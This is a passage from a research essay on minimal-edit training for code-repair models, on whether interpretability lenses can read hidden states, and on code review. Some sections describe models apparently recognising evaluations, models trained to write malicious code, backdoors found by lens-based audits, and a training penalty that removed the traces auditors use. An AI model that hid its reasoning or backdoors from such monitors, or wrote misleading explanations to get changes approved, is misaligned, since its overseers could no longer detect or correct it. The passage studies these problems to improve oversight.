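Here $b$ is 1 if the code builds and 0 if it doesn't, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the pass rate on tests that the function passed before the edit, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the pass rate on tests that it failed before the edit. $D_m$ is the size of the model's edit, calculated as (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1), and $D_h$ is the size of the original developer's edit, calculated the same way.

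A correct edit the same size as the developer's earns $1/1.33$, or 0.75. A correct edit with ten times the developer's $D$ earns $1/4.3$, or 0.23. If the model changes nothing, it still earns $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$, because the first factor is almost exactly 1 and the function passes its old tests as long as it builds.

So a correct edit needs to be fairly small to earn more than no edit. If the developer changed 50 characters on 3 lines, then $D_h = 51 \times 4 = 204$. A correct edit of 75 characters on 5 lines has $D_m = 76 \times 6 = 456$ and earns 0.58, slightly less than leaving the function unchanged.

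The risk of failure makes inaction even more attractive. If a failed attempt breaks the build, it gets no reward, so trying a developer-sized edit is better than doing nothing only when its chance of success is above about 80%.

*QiMeng-PRepair* applies its penalty only when the model is already succeeding. The model makes a group of eight attempts at each program, and each attempt earns

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 - T\,\beta\,P_i & \text{if the repair is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is incorrect.}\end{cases}$$

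The switch $T$ is 1 if the share of correct attempts reaches a threshold $\alpha$, and 0 otherwise. The penalty $P_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the edit is compared with the group's other correct edits:

$$P_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{D_i - \text{mean}(D)}{\text{std}(D)}\right),$$

where $D_i$ is the number of edited lines divided by the length of the buggy program, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The best settings were $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.05$, so the penalty needs at least seven correct attempts out of eight and never costs more than 0.05.

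An unedited program is still buggy and earns 0. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but seven edit 10% of the lines and one edits 80%. Each small repair earns about 0.98, and the rewrite earns about 0.95.

| Response | Subtracted penalty (Zhu and colleagues) | Product (*CROCODIL*) | Conditional penalty (*QiMeng-PRepair*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.2 | 0.6 if the function still builds | 0 |
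| Correct small edit | 0.1 | 0.75 | about 0.98 |
| Correct large rewrite | −0.3 | 0.23 | about 0.95 |

The training algorithm magnifies even a gap of 0.03, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When all eight attempts are correct, they differ only in edit size, and the adjusted rewards are about +0.4 for each small repair and −2.6 for the rewrite.

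A single failure in the group affects the adjusted rewards far more than differences in edit size do. If six small repairs and one rewrite are correct and one attempt fails, the adjusted rewards are about +0.4 for each small repair, +0.3 for the rewrite and −2.6 for the failure. Training then reinforces the rewrite almost as much as the small repairs. In effect, the model learns to be correct first, and edit size becomes the main influence only on programs it can already fix every time.

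The designs also need different information. Zhu and colleagues' method needs the size of a minimal repair, and *CROCODIL* needs a developer's edit to the same function. *QiMeng-PRepair* needs no reference because it compares the model's attempts only with one another. But if a model rewrites everything to the same extent on every attempt, there is no smaller edit to reward, so training does not discourage the rewriting.

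### What training changed

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can make over-editing worse. *QiMeng-PRepair* trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on bugs that the model had inserted into working programs. In the table, a minimal repair is one that passes and edits no more lines than the reference does.

| Training | Python, pass rate | Python, minimal repairs | Verilog, pass rate | Verilog, minimal repairs |
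|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| With conditional edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding correctness alone raised the pass rate on Verilog by 11 points but cut the share of minimal repairs by more than three quarters. The model had learned to rewrite programs until they worked. With the edit penalty, its repairs passed just as often, and nearly all the correct ones were minimal.

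The accuracy threshold may contribute little to this, and keeping the penalty small seems to matter more. On Python, applying the penalty to every group gave a pass rate of 90.7% with 81.7% minimal repairs, nearly the same as with the threshold. Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.25 while keeping the threshold did more harm, lowering the pass rate to 88.8% and minimal repairs to 77.9%.

Zhu and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning is needed. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 damaged programs in four ways. The first was supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate examples, on the reference repairs. The second was supervised training on the model's own passing repairs, using the three smallest of up to eight per program. The third was preference training, in which the model learned to favor its smallest passing repair over its largest. The fourth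 was reinforcement learning with the subtracted penalty.

They tested each version on the kinds of bugs it had trained on and on 20 other kinds. They also ran a general coding test, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new kinds of bugs | Excess distance, new kinds | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, reference repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
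| Supervised, own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that imitated the reference repairs appears to have memorized how to undo particular kinds of damage. More than half of its repairs to new kinds of bugs failed, and its tiny average edit size on those bugs covers only the repairs that passed. Reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits among the methods that still worked on new kinds of bugs, and it was the only method that didn't reduce general coding ability.

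A separate run with exactly one bug per program included the untrained model. Reinforcement learning cut that model's excess distance from 0.089 to 0.024 and barely changed its pass rate (74.5% before and 75.3% after). Preference training instead brought the distance down to 0.013, but the resulting model passed only 64.0% of the time.

Supervised training can produce smaller edits and more correct fixes if it emphasizes the tokens to keep. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) matched each buggy program with its fixed version and gave double weight to the tokens that the two share. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, a model with 6.7 billion parameters passed 10.1% of the time, up from 8.3% with the same training but no extra weight, and its average edit shrank from 111 characters to 81. Quadruple weight was worse on both measures, probably because the model then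 learned too little about the tokens that have to change.

Real bugs are also the best check on whether the preference learned from artificial damage generalizes. Zhu and colleagues trained their models only on Python, then tested them on single-method bugs from Defects4J.

| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Tokens edited before | Tokens edited after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 7.4% | 7.0% | 51.9 | 35.3 |
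| 14 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.5% | 40.3 | 34.5 |

The smaller model's successful edits shrank by about a third, and its pass rate barely fell. But both models fixed few of the bugs to begin with, so we can't conclude much from this about bugs that need a long or unusual repair.

### When the smallest edit is the wrong target

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with different parts of the reward. These results are for new kinds of bugs.

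| Reward | Pass rate | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Edit size and correctness | 78.2% | 0.050 |
| As above, plus a penalty for added complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 |

The second row is surprising because a model rewarded only for making small edits should learn to return the program unchanged, and every unchanged program fails.

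Zhu and colleagues attribute the result mostly to how they built the dataset. They made every bug by changing a few tokens, so a correct repair is also very small, and a model that learns to edit less moves toward the correct answer. They don't specify whether failed repairs still earned −0.2 in this run. If so, the reward still favored working code.

Even without that, the model would have gained little by leaving programs unchanged. The reference repairs for the 400 test functions have an average distance of 0.017, so returning the program unchanged would score only 0.017 better than repairing it perfectly. Cutting an excess of 0.189 to zero would gain about eleven times as much. The training programs had up to ten bugs each, so the incentive to leave them unchanged was somewhat stronger, but a model that already attempted repairs would still have gained most by trimming its rewrites.

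In *CROCODIL*, where tasks require larger changes, training cut Olmo3 7B's average edit roughly in half, but 19.9% of the trained model's outputs changed nothing. The reward of 0.6 for changing nothing helps explain this, although the model often didn't receive it because an unchanged function built in only 19–37% of these cases, depending on which model had written it. Presumably, the rest of the pull request had already altered the code around the function. These responses would therefore have earned at most about 0.22 on average. Changing nothing may still have been a reasonable choice for a model that passed all the tests on only 12–24% of tasks before training.

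The trained model also had trouble with renaming, which requires many small, consistent changes. In one task, a pull request renamed an error type from `LexError` to `Reject`. The untrained model made the replacement, but the trained model kept the old name and broke an unrelated part of the function.

The halving also overstates how much the model's successful edits shrank. On tasks that the model solved both before and after training, the average edit fell from 93 characters to 74 for code written by Qwen3.5 and from 157 to 106 for code written by GPT-OSS, but rose from 94 to 96 for code written by Olmo3.1. Much of the overall reduction therefore came from tasks that the model failed before training, after it, or both.

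Pass rates still rose on code written by every other model, for example from 16.9% to 19.1% on Qwen3.5's code, but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on Olmo3 7B's own code. The penalty thus helped the model avoid some failed rewrites but also made it leave some necessary work undone. It does not protect against small harmful changes, such as adding a special case that makes one test pass.

### Why the evidence on prompting conflicts

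In tests by Zhu and colleagues, adding one clause to the request reduced over-editing in all 50 settings and raised the pass rate in 40 of them. Other wordings also reduced over-editing. On Qwen3-14B, the excess distance was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.035 when the request asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 when it set a limit of three edited lines. Pass rates stayed within about two points of the original 79.0%.

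*CROCODIL* reports much less success with a longer prompt, which gave Olmo3 7B ten guidelines for leaving existing code alone. Relative to other models' edits, Olmo3's edits became slightly smaller on code written by three models and larger on code written by the other two, one of which was Olmo3 itself. Its pass rate rose from 12.4% to 19.3% on code by Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell from 24.1% to 12.7% on its own code.

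Two other experiments gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues asked their model to fix real Java bugs "with the minimal change". The pass rate rose from 5.8% to 8.3%, but the average edit grew from 143 characters to 149. The median edit shrank from 113 characters to 104.5, so the average may have grown because the model solved additional bugs that needed larger repairs.

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, asking GPT-4 for minimal changes raised its share of minimal repairs on Verilog from 2.3% to 22.1%, but its pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. On Python, the same request improved both figures.

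Weak models' failure to follow such instructions can be at most part of the explanation, because Zhu and colleagues found that their clause also reduced excess edits across a family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Prompt length might also matter, since one clause may be easier to follow than ten guidelines.

I think the difference in tasks is the most likely cause. Every bug in the Python benchmark can be fixed by changing at most two lines, so telling the model to preserve code also hints at the answer. In a pull request, the model first has to work out how much of the function needs to change, and telling it to change only what is necessary doesn't help with that. Testing both the short clause and the ten guidelines on both sets of tasks, with the same models, would separate the effect of the wording from that of the task.

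## Whether smaller layer updates make hidden states easier to read

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, so an overseer needs a lens to translate it into a ranked list of words. Small layer updates should make the oldest lens better at predicting a model's answer. It is much less certain that they would help an overseer see how the model reaches that answer. Newer lenses also already correct for some of the changes that a penalty on large updates would prevent.

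### Three ways to turn a state into words

A transformer with $K$ layers scores every word by computing $U\,N(x_K)$ from its final state, where $N$ is the normalization step and $U$ is the output matrix. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies those same operations to the state after an earlier layer $k$:

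$$\text{softmax}\big(U\,N(x_k)\big).$$

The final state is an earlier state plus all later updates, $x_K = x_k + \sum_{j=k+1}^{K} d_j$. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, point out that the logit lens in effect sets this sum to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers passed the state through unchanged.

The logit lens gives misleading scores when a model stores an idea in one direction and later moves it to another. Suppose a state has two entries, and the output matrix gives the word "Mars" a score equal to the first entry. An early layer might store the idea of Mars in the second entry, as $(0,5)$, and later layers might turn that into $(5,0)$. The logit lens would give "Mars" a score of 0 at the early layer, although the state already contains the idea.

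Belrose, Furman and colleagues published a correction in 2023, the tuned lens. It replaces the remaining layers with a matrix $A_k$ and a constant vector $b_k$:

$$\text{softmax}\big(U\,N(A_kx_k+b_k)\big).$$

Training adjusts $A_k$ and $b_k$ until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible on ordinary text. In the example, training would make $A_k$ move the second entry to the first. But training also rewards the lens for using any other information that helps predict the final answer, including information the model itself has not used yet.

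Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, relies on cause and effect instead. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, run a model on a text and calculate how a tiny nudge to the state at layer $k$ and word position $t$ would move the final state at that position and at every later one. The result is a Jacobian matrix. They average it over positions and over 1,000 texts to get one matrix per layer, which then takes the place of the remaining layers:

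$$J_k = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{K,t'}}{\partial x_{k,t}}\right], \qquad \text{softmax}\big(U\,N(J_kx_k)\big).$$

The averaging keeps a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word and removes most of the effects specific to one text. In the example, $J_k$ moves the second entry to the first, so "Mars" scores 5. If $J_k$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens are the same.

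### How small steps limit the logit lens's error

Leaving normalization aside, the scores at layer $k$ differ from the final scores by $U(x_K - x_k)$, so

$$\lVert Ux_K - Ux_k\rVert \;\le\; \lVert U\rVert\,\lVert x_K-x_k\rVert \;\le\; \lVert U\rVert\sum_{j=k+1}^{K}\lVert d_j\rVert .$$

Here $\lVert U\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the output matrix can stretch a vector. The error of the logit lens is therefore at most $\lVert U\rVert$ times the remaining path length. A squared-step penalty also limits this error, because $n$ remaining steps whose squared lengths sum to $C$ have a path length of at most $\sqrt{nC}$. For example, if 16 layers remain and their squared step lengths sum to 4, the remaining path length is at most 8.

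The same reasoning applies to any two words. If their output vectors (their rows of $U$) are $u_a$ and $u_b$, and the remaining path length is $R$, the gap between their scores can change by at most $\lVert u_a-u_b\rVert R$. If one word leads the other by more than this at layer $k$, it will still lead at the end. However, a penalty only makes $R$ small on average over the training data. To learn $R$ for a particular input, an overseer has to run the remaining layers, which also produces the final answer.

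Real models normalize the state first. In models such as Llama, $N$ gives every state the same length, $\sqrt m$ for a state with $m$ entries, if we count any learned scaling as part of $U$. Only the angle $\theta$ between $x_k$ and $x_K$ then matters, and the error is at most

$$\lVert U\rVert\cdot 2\sqrt m\,\sin(\theta/2).$$

The angle between a layer's hidden state and the final one can't exceed the sum of the angles by which the remaining layers turn it. For these models, a penalty on changes of direction therefore limits the error, while a penalty on raw update size may not.

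The limit is loose, though. Shibata and colleagues used a penalty to suppress the jump at the last layer, but the state still turned by about 5° there in their largest model. In a state with 4,096 entries, a turn of 5° can move the normalized state by 5.6. If the output vectors of two words differ by a vector of length 1, that movement could change the odds between the words by a factor of more than 250.

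A penalty might still help by discouraging the model from moving a concept from one entry to another. Turning $(0,5)$ into $(5,0)$ takes a displacement of about 7.1. A model penalized for this would do better to store "Mars" in the first entry from the start, where the logit lens can find it.

But the Jacobian lens can find "Mars" in the second entry of an ordinary model, with no retraining. In tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it beat the other two lenses even when Gurnee and colleagues averaged over only 10 texts. So the fair comparison is between a penalized model and an ordinary model with a better lens. For an overseer, the penalty is worth using only if it removes changes that one matrix per layer can't correct. Penalizing the layers' Jacobians, as in the penalty for image flows, would more directly make the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree.

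### A small update can decide the answer

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no, and its state before the last layer is $(100,\ 0.4)$, which has a length of almost exactly 100. The output vectors are $(0.1,\ 1)$ for "yes" and $(0.1,\ {-1})$ for "no". The logit lens gives them scores of 10.4 and 9.6, so "yes" has a probability of 69%.

The last layer then adds $(0,\ {-1})$. This update is a hundredth of the state's length and turns the state by about 0.6°. The scores become 9.4 and 10.6, and the probability of "yes" drops to 23%. Dividing the states by their length would shrink the gaps between the scores but wouldn't change which word scores higher.

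The bound allows this reversal. The two output vectors differ by a vector of length 2, so an update of size 1 can change the gap by up to 2, and "yes" led by only 0.8. The change penalty for this update would be very small, even though the update reversed the answer.

In real models too, a small part of a state can have most of the influence. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a combination of 16 directions from the Jacobian lens, which typically held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder.

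They then swapped the chosen item for another along each part, scaling the two changes to the same size. A penalty on size is therefore the same for both, but swapping along the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large part.

Small differences can also grow with depth. Another experiment replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the state's position between the two countries followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, the state stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. Near that threshold, a slight difference in an early state determines which country the later layers represent, so an overseer who reads the early state finds a mixture and can't easily tell which country that will be.

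### A straight path may leave out the steps

A strong enough penalty favors a straight path at constant speed from the first state to the last. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu made use of such paths in 2024 to explain why a model's final answer often leads from some middle layer onward. If $s = k/K$ is the fraction of the layers completed, a path of this kind gives

$$x_k = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,x_K, \qquad Ux_k = (1-s)\,Ux_0 + s\,Ux_K.$$

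Without normalization, every word's score then changes at a constant rate from its first value to its last. This helps an overseer forecast the answer, because once the final answer's score passes another word's, it stays higher.

But it also means that no word's score can rise in the middle of the network and then fall. The scores of intermediate concepts that the Jacobian lens finds often do this. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens gives "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to "6". Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on 50 questions of this kind.

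Arithmetic can take several such steps. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The number 21 reaches the top of the lens's list first, 42 follows after about another 8% of the network's depth, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers. Someone reading these lists could follow the calculation. On a perfectly straight path, the scores of 21 and 42 could not rise and then fall, so these numbers could appear only if they scored well at the start or the end.

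If such concepts disappeared, an overseer would lose safety-relevant information as well as arithmetic. In safety tests, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional" at points where the model had apparently detected that it was being evaluated. Removing the directions for those words could cause harmful behavior that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens produced "secretly" and "trick".

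The danger that a straight path would hide these concepts has been argued for, not shown by experiment. The OT-Transformer results on MNIST showed that penalized networks don't follow perfectly straight paths. A model that answers in several steps also has to pass its intermediate results from layer to layer. It might write them with small updates that leave them low in a lens's list. Or a mild penalty might spread each change over more layers and keep "spider" visible for longer.

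The tuned lens shows that a readout can predict answers well without revealing the steps that lead to them. On a question about the color of the fourth planet from the sun, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward.

The same trade-off appeared across six kinds of prompts for which Gurnee and colleagues knew the intermediate concept in advance. Of the three lenses, the Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six, and the tuned lens did worst. The tuned lens was the best at matching the model's next-word prediction, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. The readout bound concerns only this match, so an experiment that found better agreement with the final answer could miss a loss of intermediate concepts.

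### Training the middle layers to give the answer

Researchers have trained models to have readable middle layers, but mostly by asking those layers for correct answers and not by limiting change. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, used one shared classifier for all the layers. Ordinary training calculates the loss from the last state alone. Their aligned training adds up the losses from every layer's state:

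$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(Ux_k,\,y), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{2k}{K(K+1)},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $y$ is the correct answer. In a 12-layer network, the last layer gets 15% of the weight and the first layer about 1%. They alternate between this loss and the ordinary one, because the aligned loss by itself tends to make the last layer less accurate.

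A 12-layer image transformer, trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on how much each layer changes its input, reached nearly its full training accuracy at about layer 7, while an ordinary one kept improving until layer 12. The middle layers of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned with the same penalty predicted words better than those of a normally fine-tuned one.

When the aligned model stopped at the first layer that gave a confident prediction, however, it ran 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet but classified 77.96% of images correctly, compared with 80.28% for the ordinary model running all its layers.

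Aligned training also made the middle states more similar to the final state, although its loss has no similarity term. So training for readable answers can reduce change. The case for a change penalty depends on the reverse, that reducing change makes the answers more readable.

Jiang and colleagues came close to testing this. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, they added a penalty on the angle between each layer's state and the last one,

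$$\beta\sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(1-\cos(x_k,\,x_K)\big),$$

to the ordinary loss. It barely improved the accuracy of the middle layers. They suggest that the penalty makes states similar without making them useful for telling the classes apart.

That may be right, but the penalty barely made the states more similar either, so the experiment shows little about what would happen if a penalty greatly reduced the change between layers. The experiment also used images, and its penalty pulled every layer's state toward the final one, whereas most change penalties tie each layer's state to the one before it.

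Other methods penalize differences between outputs instead of states. For some image and language models that can stop early, the training loss includes a term for how far a middle layer's predicted probabilities are from the final ones. In the notation of the bound, this term shrinks $U(x_K-x_k)$ but doesn't limit changes that the output matrix $U$ maps to zero. Penalizing output differences is a more direct way to make the logit lens agree with the final answer than penalizing the whole update.

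A language model's middle layers can give readable answers even when a later layer makes a large change. LayerSkip, a method that Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the middle layers to predict words through the shared output layer. Shibata and colleagues still measured a large change in the hidden state's direction at the last layer of a LayerSkip model.

A layer can turn the hidden state substantially without making the answer harder to read. Suppose the first entry of the state is the score for "yes", the second is the score for "no", and neither score depends on the third entry. Moving from $(3,1,0)$ to $(3,1,3)$ turns the state by about 43°, but "yes" still leads by 2. The third entry could hold information for predicting later words. A penalty would discourage this turn even though the turn doesn't hide the answer.

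### What early exit shows about ordinary models

Early exit saves computation by stopping a model at a middle layer once that layer's prediction is good enough. It works only if the middle layers' predictions already match the last layer's, so it is a practical test of the logit lens.

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested early exit with a stopping rule that used the similarity between each layer's word scores and the final scores. This gave early exit an unrealistic advantage, because a real system would have to run every layer to compute that similarity. They then looked for the largest share of layers that each model could skip with an accuracy loss of at most about 5%.

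| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge (MMLU) | Layers skipped, grade-school math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Apart from GPT-OSS-20B, the newer models could skip almost nothing. Their middle states resembled the final state less than Llama2-7B's did, and the resemblance rose sharply only near the end.

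The trend also appears within a single training run. Early in the training of Pythia-12B, similarity to the final layer rose steadily with depth. By the end of training, similarity stayed low across the middle layers. Shibata and colleagues also saw the final jump grow during training in this model. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, further delayed agreement with the final layer in Qwen3-4B. A change penalty would therefore work against a tendency of ordinary training, so it might have more to improve in recent models than in older ones. It might also interfere with whatever the middle layers now do.

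The results of Curth and colleagues look more encouraging. They gave models short family stories and asked how two of the people were related. For example, if a story mentions that Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model has to answer that she is Michael's daughter. In every model they tested, from GPT-2 to models with 14 billion parameters, the logit lens gave family words a very high probability starting about two-thirds of the way through the network.

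The two results are compatible because the tests have different requirements. The family test checks for the right kind of word at one position. Early exit needs nearly the right scores at every word of an answer, and small errors add up over a long text. For many purposes, an overseer only needs to know the kind of word, which is what the family test measures.

Even so, a readable answer in the middle of a network may not be the answer the model gives. In almost all the models, the probability of family words dipped in the final layers. On the longest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first up to 50% of the time at middle layers but 10% at the end. There it often produced a blank line to fill in, which Curth and colleagues think was partly because their prompts lacked the format the model was trained to expect. An overseer who read only the middle layers would have overestimated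 how often the model answered correctly.

### How far to trust a lens

Measured readability depends on both the model and the lens used to read its hidden states, and the lenses have had mixed results. In one independent replication on GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next word lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers. Fitting the Jacobian lens on five times as many texts didn't help.

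The original results partly answer this objection. The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting Claude Sonnet 4.5's next word, and Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want the lens to show what a state contains now, not what the model will say next.

That reply doesn't explain why the logit lens also did better when the replication tested words up to five positions ahead, which the Jacobian lens should be good at finding. But the replication didn't test unspoken intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Other researchers have since reproduced several of the main findings on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Small models may keep fewer intermediate concepts in a form the Jacobian lens can find, but Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open.

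The tuned lens can also predict words better without extracting more information from the hidden state. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant vector $b_k$, which is the same for every input. Researchers who judged a change penalty by the accuracy of a tuned lens could therefore mistake better predictions for more readable states.

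Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested lenses on a task closer to an overseer's work. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to have backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger turns on. They then used lenses to turn the differences between each altered model and the original into lists of words, and checked how high a word naming the hidden behavior ranked.

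When applied to differences in the weights, the Jacobian lens usually gave better ranks than the logit lens within single layers. It rarely did so when the layers were combined, because it promoted the same unrelated words in many of them. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages the Jacobians in a way that reduces noise. It beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and ranked a word for the behavior in the top ten in 11 of them.

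In some runs, training also penalized the altered model for departing from the original on inputs without the trigger. Words for the hidden behavior then ranked much lower in the lists drawn from differences in hidden states. This penalty limited differences between two models rather than the size of layer updates within one, but the result shows that pressure toward small changes can remove the traces an auditor looks for.

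Better lenses may also make states readable that now seem unreadable. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers, and Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or the lens was responsible. A later variant of the lens stops some errors from building up as the calculation runs backward through the layers. In one test on the words "Michael Jordan", the variant gave "basketball" at layer 4, while the ordinary Jacobian lens didn't give it until layer 20. At least some of the noise therefore comes from the lens. Improving the lens also takes far less compute than pretraining a model again with a penalty.

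Even a correct reading doesn't prove that the model uses what the lens finds. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether Claude had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping in "French" changed Claude's answer when it had to name the language, but when it continued the text, it still wrote in Spanish. Because well-practiced behavior can run without the directions that the lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring those directions is enough to catch a misaligned model.

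### The missing experiment

None of these researchers trained a language model with a penalty on its layer updates and then measured how accurately a lens could read its hidden states or how often an auditor succeeded. Jiang and colleagues came closest with their angle penalty, but it hardly changed the hidden states.

The family stories would suit such an experiment. Their difficulty depends on the number of relations to combine, and the intermediate results are single words that a lens can show. For example, in a story about a man's wife, her son and her son's son, a model may first work out "son" and then "grandson". Small models can learn the task through fine-tuning, so researchers could train many of them.

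To test whether smaller layer updates make hidden states easier to read, researchers would train models with different strengths of a penalty on changes in the hidden state's direction, along with equally accurate models without the penalty. They would need to repeat each setting with different random seeds and check that the penalized models aren't just adding a large fixed component to every state.

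After fitting all three lenses anew to each model, they could take four measurements:

- how often the logit lens agrees with the final answer at each layer
- how often the known intermediate relation appears near the top of a lens's list
- whether swapping that relation for another changes the answer accordingly
- how often an auditor with access to the lens finds a planted habit, such as answering "uncle" whenever a certain name appears

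In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states could identify almost every scene property they tested, including the colors of background objects not mentioned in the question. A hidden state may contain nearly everything about an input, so the difficulty for an auditor is working out which parts of it affect the answer.

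The penalty should raise the first measurement if the bound is a good guide, and lower the second if straight paths leave out steps, with a larger drop on stories that combine many relations. For an overseer, the most important comparison is between penalized models and ordinary ones read with the Jacobian lens, since the lens needs no change to training.

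## Whether smaller edits make human review more reliable

Smaller edits make oversight more reliable only if they help reviewers catch more faults. Reviewers may prefer a small edit to a large one and finish reviewing it sooner without catching more of its faults. For example, suppose a function that should add two numbers contains `return a - b`. Changing the line to `return a * b` is as small an edit as the correct repair, `return a + b`, and just as quick to read, but the function still doesn't add.

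### What reviewers prefer

Zhu and colleagues checked their measure of over-editing against human judgment. Three annotators with five to ten years of software development experience compared 100 pairs of patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same damaged program and passed all its tests. The annotators chose which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code, without knowing which model had written each patch or how it had scored.

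A majority of the three developers chose the patch with the smaller excess edit distance 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% of the time for faithfulness, excluding pairs on which they reached no decision. All three agreed on ease of review for 77 of the 100 pairs. A measure of added branching and nesting matched the majority's choice on ease of review only 72.7% of the time. Edit size is therefore a good guide to what these developers wanted to review, though there were only three of them and the researchers knew them personally.

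The annotators didn't have to find faults, nobody timed them, and every patch they saw had passed its tests. A patch that passes can still be harmful, since about a third of the largest rewrites in the same study changed a function's outputs or side effects without failing a test. The comparison didn't measure whether reviewers would notice such changes more often in shorter patches.

How pleasant a change is to review depends on more than its size. In *What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review*, Ram, Sawant and colleagues (2018) interviewed ten developers and collected ratings of 98 real changes from 35 reviewers who had just reviewed them. Small changes and well-described changes mostly got four or five stars out of five. One reviewer praised a change for being small but gave it one star, apparently because it had no description.

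Nine of the ten interviewees wanted the author to explain why a change was needed. The tenth relied on the code alone, because "the code cannot lie and users do lie." His objection matters more when the author is an AI system under oversight, since the system would also write the explanation, and a persuasive one could lead reviewers to approve a bad change.

Reviewers gave high ratings to most changes that came without tests. They can evidently find a change easy to review even when they lack a basic piece of evidence that it works.

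### What reviewers catch

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, measured fault detection directly. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. The researchers had planted faults in all three. The last column gives the average review time divided by the number of lines.

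| Change | Lines shown | Faults | Average share found | Average time | Time per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 59% | 8.5 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Large, A | 490 | 9 | 35% | 23.9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Large, B | 233 | 10 | 35% | 26.9 minutes | 7 seconds |

Some faults are harder to spot than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared detection rates for a single kind of fault, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the small change. Change A contained two such faults, and reviewers caught them 32–40% of the time, depending on the fault and on whether they reviewed A before or after B.

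The small change always came first, so reviewers were fresher when they read it. Tiredness probably explains little of the gap, though, because they caught the swapped arguments about as often in their second large review as in their first. The figures also leave out 37 people who gave up during one of the large reviews.

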